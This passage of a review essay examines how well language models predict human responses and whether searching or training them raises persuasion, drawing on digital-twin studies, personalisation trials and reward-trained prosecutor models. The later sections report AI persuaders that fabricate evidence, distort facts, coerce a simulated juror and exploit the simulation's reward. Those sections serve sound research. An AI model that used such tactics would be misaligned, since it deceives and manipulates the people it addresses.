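| Qwen3-8B, a small model, simply asked | 53.7% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Classifier that uses only words and word pairs | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, simply asked | 72.1% | 0.64 | 0.37 |
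| Qwen3-8B trained on past clicks | 86.5% | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The last column is a rough estimate because the real gaps vary and the headlines' effects may not be normally distributed. It is probably more accurate than the column before it, which ignores how Jung and An selected the pairs. A harder test in the same study also suggests moderate accuracy. The best trained model picked the most-clicked headline in 47% of all 4,407 groups of test headlines, including groups with no clear winner.

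General ability helped less than relevant data. Opus 5.5 is a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, but when asked directly, it was 2.6 points less accurate than a simple classifier that used numerical summaries of the headlines' meaning. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on clicks, beat every large model that Jung and An only prompted. Part of the problem is that a model not trained on clicks seems to answer as people do when asked what they like. Qwen3-8B favoured headlines phrased as questions, but readers clicked those less.

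Memory probably explains little of this, even though the Upworthy tests are public, because a model that remembered the winners would have done better than Qwen3-8B's 53.7%. Jung and An describe an earlier benchmark with a similar gap, in which models predicted which of two tweets by the same brand got more likes. GPT-4o was right 60% to 62% of the time when given ten examples, while a smaller model trained on like counts was right 76% to 81% of the time. The brands did not assign those tweets at random, however, so some of the difference in likes may come from when the tweets were shown and to whom.

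The advantage of training also depends on the behaviour being predicted. Training added 20 points of accuracy in predicting likes on short videos. In predicting news clicks, a trained model did no better than a prompted model given the reader's reading history. No model using text alone did much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video. Donors reading a letter may be more like people deciding whether to click than people deciding whether to keep watching, but nobody has shown this.

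### The range of r for new messages

For new messages on a fixed topic, the evidence suggests that a language model with no results from the audience in question makes predictions that correlate with actual results at an r of about 0 to 0.4. The lower end fits the small untrained model and Anthropic's finding that a model's scores did not track persuasion, and the upper end comes from Opus 5.5 on headlines. A model that has learned from thousands of randomised tests on the same audience can probably reach about 0.6.

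Both figures rest largely on clicks, which are easier to measure than beliefs and may be easier to predict. Given these figures, in the earlier example where the average letter moves people by 2 points, the best-scoring of 100 letters would move them by up to about 3 points without such data and by about 3.5 with it. The figures also apply only to messages like those people already write. No one has measured r for the strange messages a long search might find.

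## Can one person's response be predicted, and does it help?

A charity that knows which letter works best on average still doesn't know which would work best on a particular donor. Some sceptics say it can't find out because individual minds are opaque, and that a persuasive system will therefore never gain extra power from knowing its target. Researchers have tested both claims and found that individuals are hard to predict, but that language models can persuade people whose responses they predict poorly.

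### Predicting how a life will go

The Fragile Families study has followed children born in large US cities around 2000, interviewing their parents, their teachers and the children themselves. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, turned it into a contest. They gave out data on 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine, with 12,942 variables for each family. They then asked for predictions of six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Contestants could see the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest. The score was

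R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

so perfect predictions would score 1, and predictions no better than the average would score 0.

Of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions, the best scored about 0.2 on school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 on the other four outcomes, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.45 and 0.22 between predictions and outcomes. A simple regression on four facts did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many others. Three facts described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine.

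The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. They were also wrong about the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes, such as a child with very low grades. This suggests that the data lacked whatever set those families apart, in which case a better method would not have helped much. A charity might likewise find that a thick file on a donor predicts the donor's response little better than a few well-chosen facts.

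But far more chance events can happen in six years of family life than in the few minutes a donor spends on a letter. Salganik and colleagues expect predictability to vary with the outcome, the data and the time gap. Their contest is good evidence that lives are hard to predict, but much weaker evidence that reactions to messages are.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a language model that answers questions as one real person would, using detailed information about that person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers put the whole transcript, 6,491 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running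 American survey of attitudes and behaviour, the twins chose the same answer as the people they imitated 68.85% of the time.

People don't always agree with themselves either. When the same participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their answers. Park and colleagues therefore divided one figure by the other:

normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's own consistency = 0.85

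Dividing a model's accuracy by the participants' own consistency is reasonable, because we can't expect a model to match answers that people gave more or less by chance. But it makes weak predictions look strong, because a method that uses no information about the individual also scores well. In a 2026 revision of the paper, which used Claude Opus 5.5, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. Guessing the most common answer to every question was right 59.3% of the time, a normalised accuracy of 75%.

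The new twins, which had each person's survey answers as well as the interview, were right 72.8% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 92%. A fairer measure counts only the improvement over always guessing the most common answer. These twins closed about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and people's consistency in repeating their own answers, while twins given only demographic facts closed about a twentieth. The new twins' predictions therefore reflect real knowledge of individuals, and the revised paper gives some idea of its source. In the interviews, people stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

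The twins did much worse at predicting what people do with money. Participants played five economic games with real stakes, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins given interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21, so there was room for better predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. The games are the more relevant test for a charity.

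### High accuracy, weak correlation

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions each. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the original digital twins built from this dataset had an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 after normalising. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, asked their twins the same questions, and compared the answers on 164 outcomes.

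| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (answers drawn at random) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (the language model's own guess) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the length of the answer scale. Even random answers score 0.629, because two points on a short scale are seldom far apart. The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond the demographic facts. They improved the correlation, which measures how well the twins predict who would answer higher or lower than others, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

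Predictions can be accurate but poorly correlated with people's answers, or the reverse. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time and can't tell them apart. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is equally accurate but puts them in the right order. The twins behaved more like the first model. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the language model would have given with no information about the person than to those of their human counterparts.

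Correlations can also look high because of how researchers calculate them. Nearly every donor cares more about clean water than about opera houses, so a model that predicts the same ratings for every donor will correlate well with each donor's ratings across causes. But it can't tell which donors care most about water. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues calculated their correlations across questions for each person, while their own are across people for each question. The charity needs correlations across people to decide who should get which letter.

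The choice of language model doesn't seem to explain Columbia's poor results. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, but the best correlation was 0.232, with GPT-4.1. The content of the questions probably matters more. The 2026 twins of Park and colleagues did well on general attitudes, which a long interview often touches on, whereas Columbia's twins had to guess how someone would react to something new. Columbia's twins did even worse on political questions and on questions where one answer looks more respectable than another. Predicting someone's reaction to a new letter is closer to the task in the Columbia studies.

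Charities also rarely have this much information. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. *Synthetic Personalities* notes that no published study had yet built twins from the kind of data companies already hold, such as customer and loyalty-scheme records.

### What a poor model of one donor is worth

A correlation of 0.2 may still be useful. To see how useful, we can extend the formula for selecting letters. Suppose a letter's effect on a donor is the average effect μ, plus the letter's general quality, which is the same for every donor, plus its fit with this donor in particular. Quality and fit vary between letters with standard deviations σ_q and σ_f, and the response model predicts them with accuracies r_q and r_f. If everything is normal and independent, a charity that picks the best of n letters for each donor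 separately has an average effect of

μ + e(n) × √( (r_q × σ_q)² + (r_f × σ_f)² )

provided that it gives each prediction the weight its accuracy deserves. A charity that picks one letter for everybody gets μ + e(n) × r_q × σ_q. The difference between the two is the gain from personalisation. With 100 letters and both standard deviations at 1 point, the gain in points is:

| | Accuracy on fit 0.2 | Accuracy on fit 0.6 |
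|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on quality 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy on quality 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.62 |

Because the two terms are squared, a weak prediction of fit adds very little to a decent prediction of quality. The better the charity is at finding letters that work on everyone, the less it gains from a rough idea of what suits each donor.

The 0.2 column uses the correlation from Columbia's twins. That is probably too high, because the twins predicted people's answers, and the climate experiment described earlier found that models predict answers better than they predict the effect of a message. But donors may differ more than the table assumes. If fit varied twice as much as quality, the gains at an accuracy of 0.2 would be 0.5 and 0.3 points. If all donors reacted to letters in the same way, however, even a perfect model of each donor would produce no gain.

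Most experiments would miss a gain as small as 0.15 points. An experiment just large enough to detect a 2-point difference would need about 180 times as many participants to detect a 0.15-point one. Trials of personalisation could therefore give conflicting results about whether it works, even if it has the same small effect in all of them.

### Trials that told the sender about the listener

Those trials disagree. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and Gallotti, 2025) reports the best-known gain. In the experiment, 900 people debated a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received personal information about the participant, which Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* lists as gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation.

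When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Equivalently, the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was human, with a 95% interval from 26% to 161%. Gizmodo reported that the AI was "64.4% more persuasive", which mistakes a share of untied debates for the size of an effect.

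The comparison with humans doesn't isolate the value of the information, since GPT-4 might beat people without it. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, found that GPT-4 without personal information also did better than humans, but not significantly so (p = 0.31). A significant result with the information and a non-significant one without it don't show that the information made the difference. The relevant comparison is between the two versions of GPT-4, and we can estimate it roughly:

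1. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.19 on the logarithm of the odds.
2. If the result without personal information was equally precise, a p-value of 0.31 means that GPT-4 raised the odds by about 21%.
3. Dividing 1.81 by 1.21 gives 1.5, so personal information raised the odds by about half.
4. The 95% interval around that figure runs from about 4% to about 116%.

So the information probably helped, but the experiment can hardly say by how much.

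Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, directly compared generic and personalized messages. In May 2024, they ran two experiments in the United States, one on immigration with 1,862 participants and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to move each participant away from their initial position. Some participants read a generic message, and some read one that GPT-4 had written using the traits and beliefs they had reported at the start of the survey. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a technique that gets people to find their own reasons for changing.

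Argyle and colleagues predicted that the tailored message would beat the generic one and that the conversations would beat both. All four approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points compared with the control conditions, and none of the other three clearly beat the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points or more.

The two studies' results overlap, although they look contradictory. A standard conversion turns the debate study's 50% rise in odds into about 0.22 standard deviations. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 0 to 100 scale, that is about 4.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 8.5. A true gain of about one point would fall inside that interval and be too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect. The conversion is crude, and the other study used single messages instead of debates, so we can't rule out a real difference.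 But the format is an odd explanation for a bigger gain in debates. A debater can learn about its opponent by asking, so information given in advance should matter most when there is only one message.

Other studies are similarly divided. Matz and colleagues (2024) found a gain, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found little or none. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) describes the gains in the first group of studies as people perceiving personalised content as more persuasive, which isn't the same as changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) mentions experiments in which researchers varied the emotional language and personality of an AI that asked for charitable donations. People's trust and empathy changed, but their donations did not change consistently. Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because some studies measure how people perceive a message and others measure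 whether it changes what they think or do.

The measured gain from tailoring also depends on the message used for comparison. *Sensed but Not Told* points out that the large studies finding small gains compared tailored messages with strong generic ones. If a generic letter already gives the best reasons for building wells, mentioning the donor's age adds little.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* tested donation appeals written by people and by language models. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. The paper suggests that writers and recipients were better matched in the study where personalising helped. In both studies, appeals personalised with false information did worse than generic ones, so a charity with out-of-date records could lose money by personalising. If a well-fitted letter raises £1 more than a generic one and a badly fitted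 letter raises £1 less, the charity has to be right about more than half of its donors to gain from personalising.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study, found that personalisation increased persuasion, but by much less than using larger models or training them to persuade. Together, the trials suggest that telling a model who the listener is produces a small average gain, probably about a point and possibly less.

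Salvi and Gallotti, and Argyle and colleagues, gave GPT-4 some facts about each person and let it write. They did not have it search for the best message for each person, so a small gain from their method doesn't tell us what that search would achieve with an accurate model of the person. The digital twin results suggest that no such model exists yet for most purposes.

### Persuading without reading the listener

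Age and political affiliation are only indirect clues to what someone thinks. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion both when the persuader knows exactly what the listener believes and wants and when it has to find out.

One experiment used a game about three policy proposals, each of which affects three things. In one version, the proposals concern AI, and they affect its safety, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose, say, proposal A. The target doesn't know four of them and starts out preferring C. If the target learns two particular facts, A becomes the best choice, but if the target learns all four missing facts, B does. So the persuader has to reveal some facts and withhold others, and which ones to reveal depends on what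 the target knows and values. In half of the games, the persuader could see this information on the screen. In the other half, the persuader had to ask for it.

Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two spoil the plan and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance that both needed facts come up. The result is highest at n = 6, where it is 7.5%.

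Moore and colleagues compared how well humans and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, persuaded three kinds of target. The first was a program that always chose the best proposal given its values and the facts it had, answered questions honestly and never volunteered information. The second was a person assigned values to act on, with a bonus for choosing well. The third was a person acting on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

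| Target | o3, mind hidden | o3, mind shown | People, mind hidden | People, mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When o3 tried to persuade the program and had to discover its beliefs and values, it did no better than chance. It won 6% of games, and revealing five facts at random would win about 7%. It asked 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 facts, while human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. When it was shown the program's beliefs and values, o3 easily worked out what to say and won three times as often as people did.

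Against human targets, o3 no longer needed the information to do well. When the target's mind was hidden, it asked less than one question per game on average and still won about half the time. Moore and colleagues also calculated what the program would have chosen after reading the same conversations. In the role-playing games with hidden minds, o3 won 51% of games against people, but its messages would have persuaded the program in only 2%.

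This was not because people reasoned badly. In the role-playing games, the targets' choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and in 19% of games they were better. Some proposals suited both sides, and people may have been willing to help the persuader when they lost nothing by it. They also tended to say what they wanted without being asked. When people acted on their own values, a persuader could try to change those values. In one conversation, o3 seems to have argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

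The results with human targets are less secure than the table suggests. Of the 422 games with people's own values, Moore and colleagues excluded 224 because the target's first choice didn't match the values estimated from the survey. That left o3 with 23 games in the hidden condition and 18 in the other, so its 94% is 17 wins out of 18. The difference between 43% and 94% is statistically significant under the planned exclusions, but not under looser ones. When minds were hidden, o3's lead over human persuaders was not significant with either kind of human target. o3's failure against the program could also have causes other than a poor grasp of minds, such as difficulty planning over several steps or dealing with a partner that never helps. Several generations of models have followed o3 and may be better at asking questions.

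Even so, the experiments count against the idea that a persuader must first work out what the other person believes and wants. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relies on associations between what people say and which arguments tend to work, without modeling how beliefs and desires cause choices. That is still compatible with prediction plus search. It also weakens the opacity objection, because a system that wins half its games while asking almost nothing doesn't need to know what the other person is thinking.

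But it supports proponents less than they might hope, because o3 may have won mainly by giving people more information rather than by modelling them. Clark's newsletter also suggested this explanation.

When o3 did know what the target knew and wanted, it used that knowledge very well, at least against the program. The benefit was much larger than any personalisation trial has found, probably because the knowledge was about the very question under discussion. A chatbot learns more from a donor saying that she worries about a charity's overheads than from her age and postcode. But Argyle and colleagues also drew on people's beliefs to tailor messages, without clear benefit. Knowing a listener's beliefs may matter more in the game, where the persuader can win only by choosing which facts to leave out, than when it only has to make a good case.

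## Experiments that searched a model and then tried the result on people

A few experiments come close to testing the whole argument. Researchers fitted a model to people's responses, searched it for an input that should produce a chosen response, and then tried that input on people. The clearest successes come from outside persuasion, where the response is much simpler than a belief.

### Games, sentences and pictures

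Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, steered people's choices in three simple games. In one, players repeatedly chose between two options, and some choices earned a reward. The researchers trained a neural network, the response model, on records of people playing until it could predict a player's next choice from the earlier choices and rewards. They then used this model as a simulated player to train a second system, the adversary, to place the rewards so that the player would favour one particular option. They tested the adversary on real players only after training it entirely on the simulated one.

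Over 100 rounds, the adversary had to place 25 rewards behind each option, so it could not simply assign more rewards to its target. People still chose the target about 70% of the time. The adversary put rewards behind the target early, while players were still making up their minds. It saved many of the other option's rewards for rounds when the player was almost sure to pick the target and miss them.

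In another game, people had to press a button for one symbol but not for another. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols, and it raised mistakes by almost 25% compared with a random order. In the last game, a person invested money with the adversary over ten rounds, and the adversary decided how much to give back. The researchers used the same method to train one version to keep as much as possible and another to make the two sides' earnings equal, and both largely succeeded.

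Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, tried to change people's brain activity rather than their choices. Five people read 1,000 sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers used the internal workings of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019, to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to each sentence. They then searched about 1.8 million other sentences for those with the highest and lowest predicted responses, and had three new people read 500 of them. The language areas responded far more strongly to the sentences with high predicted responses than to ordinary sentences, and hardly at all to those with low predicted responses.

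The model's accuracy on ordinary sentences was modest. Its correlation was about 0.38, and noise in the scans would have limited even a perfect model to about 0.56. Searching 1.8 million sentences made up for this. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 250 lie about 3.8 standard deviations above the average, so a large effect remains even with a good deal of error.

*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) gives the best evidence on premise 4, that what works on the model works on people. Programs that recognise objects in pictures are easy to fool. A change too small for a person to notice can make a program label a dog as a bird. Gaziv and colleagues used such programs as response models. They searched for small changes to a picture that would make the program label it as a different animal, then asked people what they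 saw.

When the researchers searched an ordinary program for small changes to photographs, the changes they found hardly affected people's answers. When they searched a program trained to resist such changes, equally small ones strongly altered what people reported, often to the animal the researchers had chosen. People were nearly as sensitive to these changes as the program was. Programs trained this way usually do slightly worse than ordinary ones on unaltered photographs, so a researcher who had compared the two on those photographs would have had no reason to expect that only one of them could guide a search to something that works on people.

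### Why beliefs may be harder to steer

Learning to predict how donors respond to a letter takes many more people than learning to predict players in the first game. Each player made 100 choices, a few seconds apart, and the researchers knew which option the player picked each time. A donor responds to a letter once, perhaps weeks later, and the charity can't tell how much of the response the letter caused.

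Players also had no settled view about which option to choose, and no reason to defend one. A belief about immigration is connected to a person's other beliefs, their friends' opinions and what they have said in public, and these can lead the person back to their old view after the experiment ends. The lab effects had to last only long enough for someone to press a button or read a sentence, whereas a persuader usually wants the new belief to last until an election or a purchase.

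Finally, the search stayed close to the data because the adversary played real people at the same game the response model was trained on, with two options and a fixed number of rounds. A conversation about politics is much less constrained, and each reply affects what the other person says next.

However, some of the behavior that online platforms want from people resembles these tasks. A click takes a second, the platform sees it at once, and the same user will make many more that day. The game results are therefore more relevant to Chollet's worry about feeds than to changes of belief.

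### Choosing each reply with a model of the listener

The closest test on beliefs is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which found only a small gain from personalisation. It reports three experiments in the United Kingdom with 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 0 to 100 scale, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 positions and lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A control group gave ratings without having a persuasive conversation.

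The response model was a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict how much a participant's belief would change, given the conversation so far. In the later experiments, a language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the last experiment), and the response model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

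The search raised the average effect of two openly available Meta models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. But the search did little for commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively. It made no difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, for a weighted average gain of 0.63 points over a baseline of 9.8.

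Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller because commercial models give more consistent replies, which leaves the response model less variety to choose from. They also regard their result as a lower bound, because they assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies and all the candidate replies followed it. The response model therefore could not switch from, say, storytelling to statistics.

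The gain is evidence that the response model's forecasts were useful, but we can't tell from it how much more a better model would have gained. In the selection formula, the gain depends on r multiplied by σ, so we can't work out either one from the gain alone. If the response model's accuracy, r, was 0.3, a perfect model choosing among the same replies would have gained about 7.7 points on the open models instead of 2.32. If r was 0.6, a perfect model would have gained only about 3.9 points.

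Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This worked less well than predicting what would persuade, adding only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without it (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 | 32% |
| Search, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 | 6% |
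| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 | 15% |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 | 5% |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 | 27% |

The figure for computing power comes from a line fitted across models spanning more than four orders of magnitude in size, and the row applies it to the largest models of 2025. Among the open models alone, which all had the same basic chat training, a tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points. Search therefore did as much for an open model as training it with about 18 times more computing power. The biggest difference, 3.50 points, was between two versions of GPT-4o and came from changes OpenAI made to their later training between August 2024 and March 2025. The two versions are thought to be the same size.

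The small gain from personalisation matters more here than in the trials described earlier, which only gave a language model information about the listener and had it write. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried giving the response model the participant's starting opinion, their explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party, so that it searched for the best reply for that person. No form of personalisation added more than 1 point. The comparison version still had everything the participant had said in the conversation, so the result measures how much the extra information adds beyond that. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people respond to political arguments in fairly similar ways, which would explain the small gain.

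### More facts, and more false ones

Telling models to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy. Moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing) did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among the commercial models.

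The amount of information explains less of the gain from the search. On the open models, choosing replies with the response model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, they would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. This estimate is rough, because the 0.30 comes from comparing strategies, and claims a response model selects may be better than average. But it suggests that the response model was picking up something besides the amount of information, which is what premise 2 needs.

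The gains in persuasion came with losses in accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample (r = 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. Searching for persuasive replies lowered the share of accurate claims from the open models by 2.2 percentage points. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor.

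*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports a test of whether false claims persuade better, as they might if a speaker can invent exactly what the argument needs. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger open model to make up information, it made more false claims than when they told it to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers had allowed for the total number of claims. The falsehoods therefore look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly than a cause of the persuasion. Listeners still hear them, though, and the response model did not penalize them because its scores did not depend on truth.

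Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI could be if someone combined everything that worked. They trained a statistical model on part of the data and used it to predict which combinations of language model, instructions, training and personalisation would persuade best in the rest. Using separate data for the predictions guards against the winner's curse. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among participants who had disagreed with the position beforehand, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims in each of the 500 conversations, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

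A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the first experiment still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change in their views. Hackenburg and colleagues, who paid the participants, warn that people may not otherwise choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. They call this perhaps the most important limit on using such systems in practice.

### Practising on a simulated juror

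Choosing the best of 12 replies is a fairly limited search. Two papers from October 2026 go further by training the language model itself to write more persuasive messages. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models entirely on simulated listeners, using the same Old Bailey trial records as Cheng and colleagues. The model played the prosecutor. It was given a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to convince a juror played by another language model. After each turn, the juror rated how likely the defendant was to be guilty, and the prosecutor's reward was essentially the total rise in that rating.

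Against a "stubborn" juror who began 10% sure of guilt, an 8-billion-parameter prosecutor raised the juror's belief by an average of 37 percentage points before training. After training, it raised that belief by an average of 86 points, to about 96%. Under the assumptions of *Bayesian Persuasion*, the juror's average belief would have stayed at 10%.

The prosecutors also learned to invent more evidence. They made up about one claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards. Nearly every transcript with the stubborn juror contained at least one invented claim. They also distorted real evidence more often and began telling the juror what probability of guilt to report. The number of different dishonest or coercive tactics per trial rose by more than 25%. The behavior carried over to settings the models had not trained in, where they played a house seller and a nutritionist.

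One trained prosecutor cited a surveillance video from a pub, though the trials in the collection took place between 1674 and 1913. A human juror would surely have objected, but the simulated juror had little reason to, because its instructions stated that all the evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. The training therefore exploited a feature of the simulation, the kind of failure Gao and colleagues found when they searched too hard against a reward model. The rise from 10% to 96% is almost no evidence of how far these models could persuade a person, but it is much better evidence of what a system learns when only the listener's belief counts.

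Wei and colleagues used the same language model to play the juror and to spot dishonest tactics. They checked its judgements of the tactics in 30 transcripts against human annotators, who agreed with 95% of them. They also asked the prosecutor models whether their own invented claims were true. The models became worse at recognising inventions as training went on, so at least some of the false claims were probably mistakes rather than lies.

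Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 transcripts on the same 100 cases, controlling for the strength of each case, to see which tactics the reward favoured. The tactics most strongly linked to persuasion included distorting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe, but also some that the researchers classed as legitimate, such as logical argument. An honest prosecutor could therefore still do well, but training produced dishonest methods because nothing discouraged them.

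They then tried several remedies:

- Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt, or training the model first on honest examples, helped at the start. The benefit faded as the model practised, and its written reasoning sometimes showed that it knew a tactic was forbidden just before it used it.
- Teaching the model to recognise invented evidence made it almost perfect at the task, but it went on inventing evidence in court.
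- Subtracting points from the reward for each dishonest or coercive tactic cut their number by more than half.

With the penalty, training improved the two main prosecutors' average effect on the juror by about 27% and 26%, compared with 76% and 132% when they were trained on persuasion alone. Adding honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, to the penalty gave a better compromise. Coercion was easier to remove than distortion. The same pattern appeared when a different language model played the juror, but none of these tests used human jurors.

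### Practising on past readers' ratings

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested their models on people. Their training signal also came from people, through Anthropic's 2024 persuasion study, in which readers rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages. The first used text from conspiracy websites, which made the model willing to write whatever they asked for. The second taught it to write arguments like those in Anthropic's data. In the third, they showed it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer whichever had raised a reader's rating more.

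They then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. Each participant read texts from only one source. The control group read a single sentence stating each position. The models personalised their texts to each reader. The table shows the average change in agreement, in units of the rating scale.

| Source of the texts | Participants | Change in agreement |
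|---|---|---|
| Control sentence | 156 | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy training only | 164 | 0.103 |
| Then trained on arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| Then trained on readers' preferences | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Training on arguments made a clear difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The preference stage, which comes closest to optimising for a predicted response, added 0.03, which was not significant. The results therefore did not show the expected gain in persuasion from making arguments more like the earlier winners.

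However, the study was too small to rule out a useful gain. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval around 0.03 runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24. Hackenburg and colleagues gained 2.32 points from search on open models. That is about 0.12 standard deviations, assuming, as before, that opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and it falls well inside the interval.

The two studies also seem to disagree about imitation, which helped in one and not in the other, but they started with different models. The models in the British experiments could already hold a conversation and had instructions to persuade, so they had less to gain from examples. The model that Dalmiere and colleagues started from had most recently learned to write like a conspiracy website, and much of its improvement may have come from learning to write an argument at all.

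Surprisingly, GPT-4's texts moved people no further than a single sentence did, although a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points in the British experiments. Dalmiere and colleagues had also given GPT-4 a persuasive prompt and the reader's profile. The small model may therefore have outperformed GPT-4 because of how they used GPT-4, so the result isn't strong evidence that a little training beats a more capable model. They did not register their plan in advance, they measured opinions only straight after reading, and the effect of training depended on people's prior opinions. They measured only changes in opinion, so we can't tell whether training on persuasive arguments also made the texts less accurate, as Wei and colleagues would predict.

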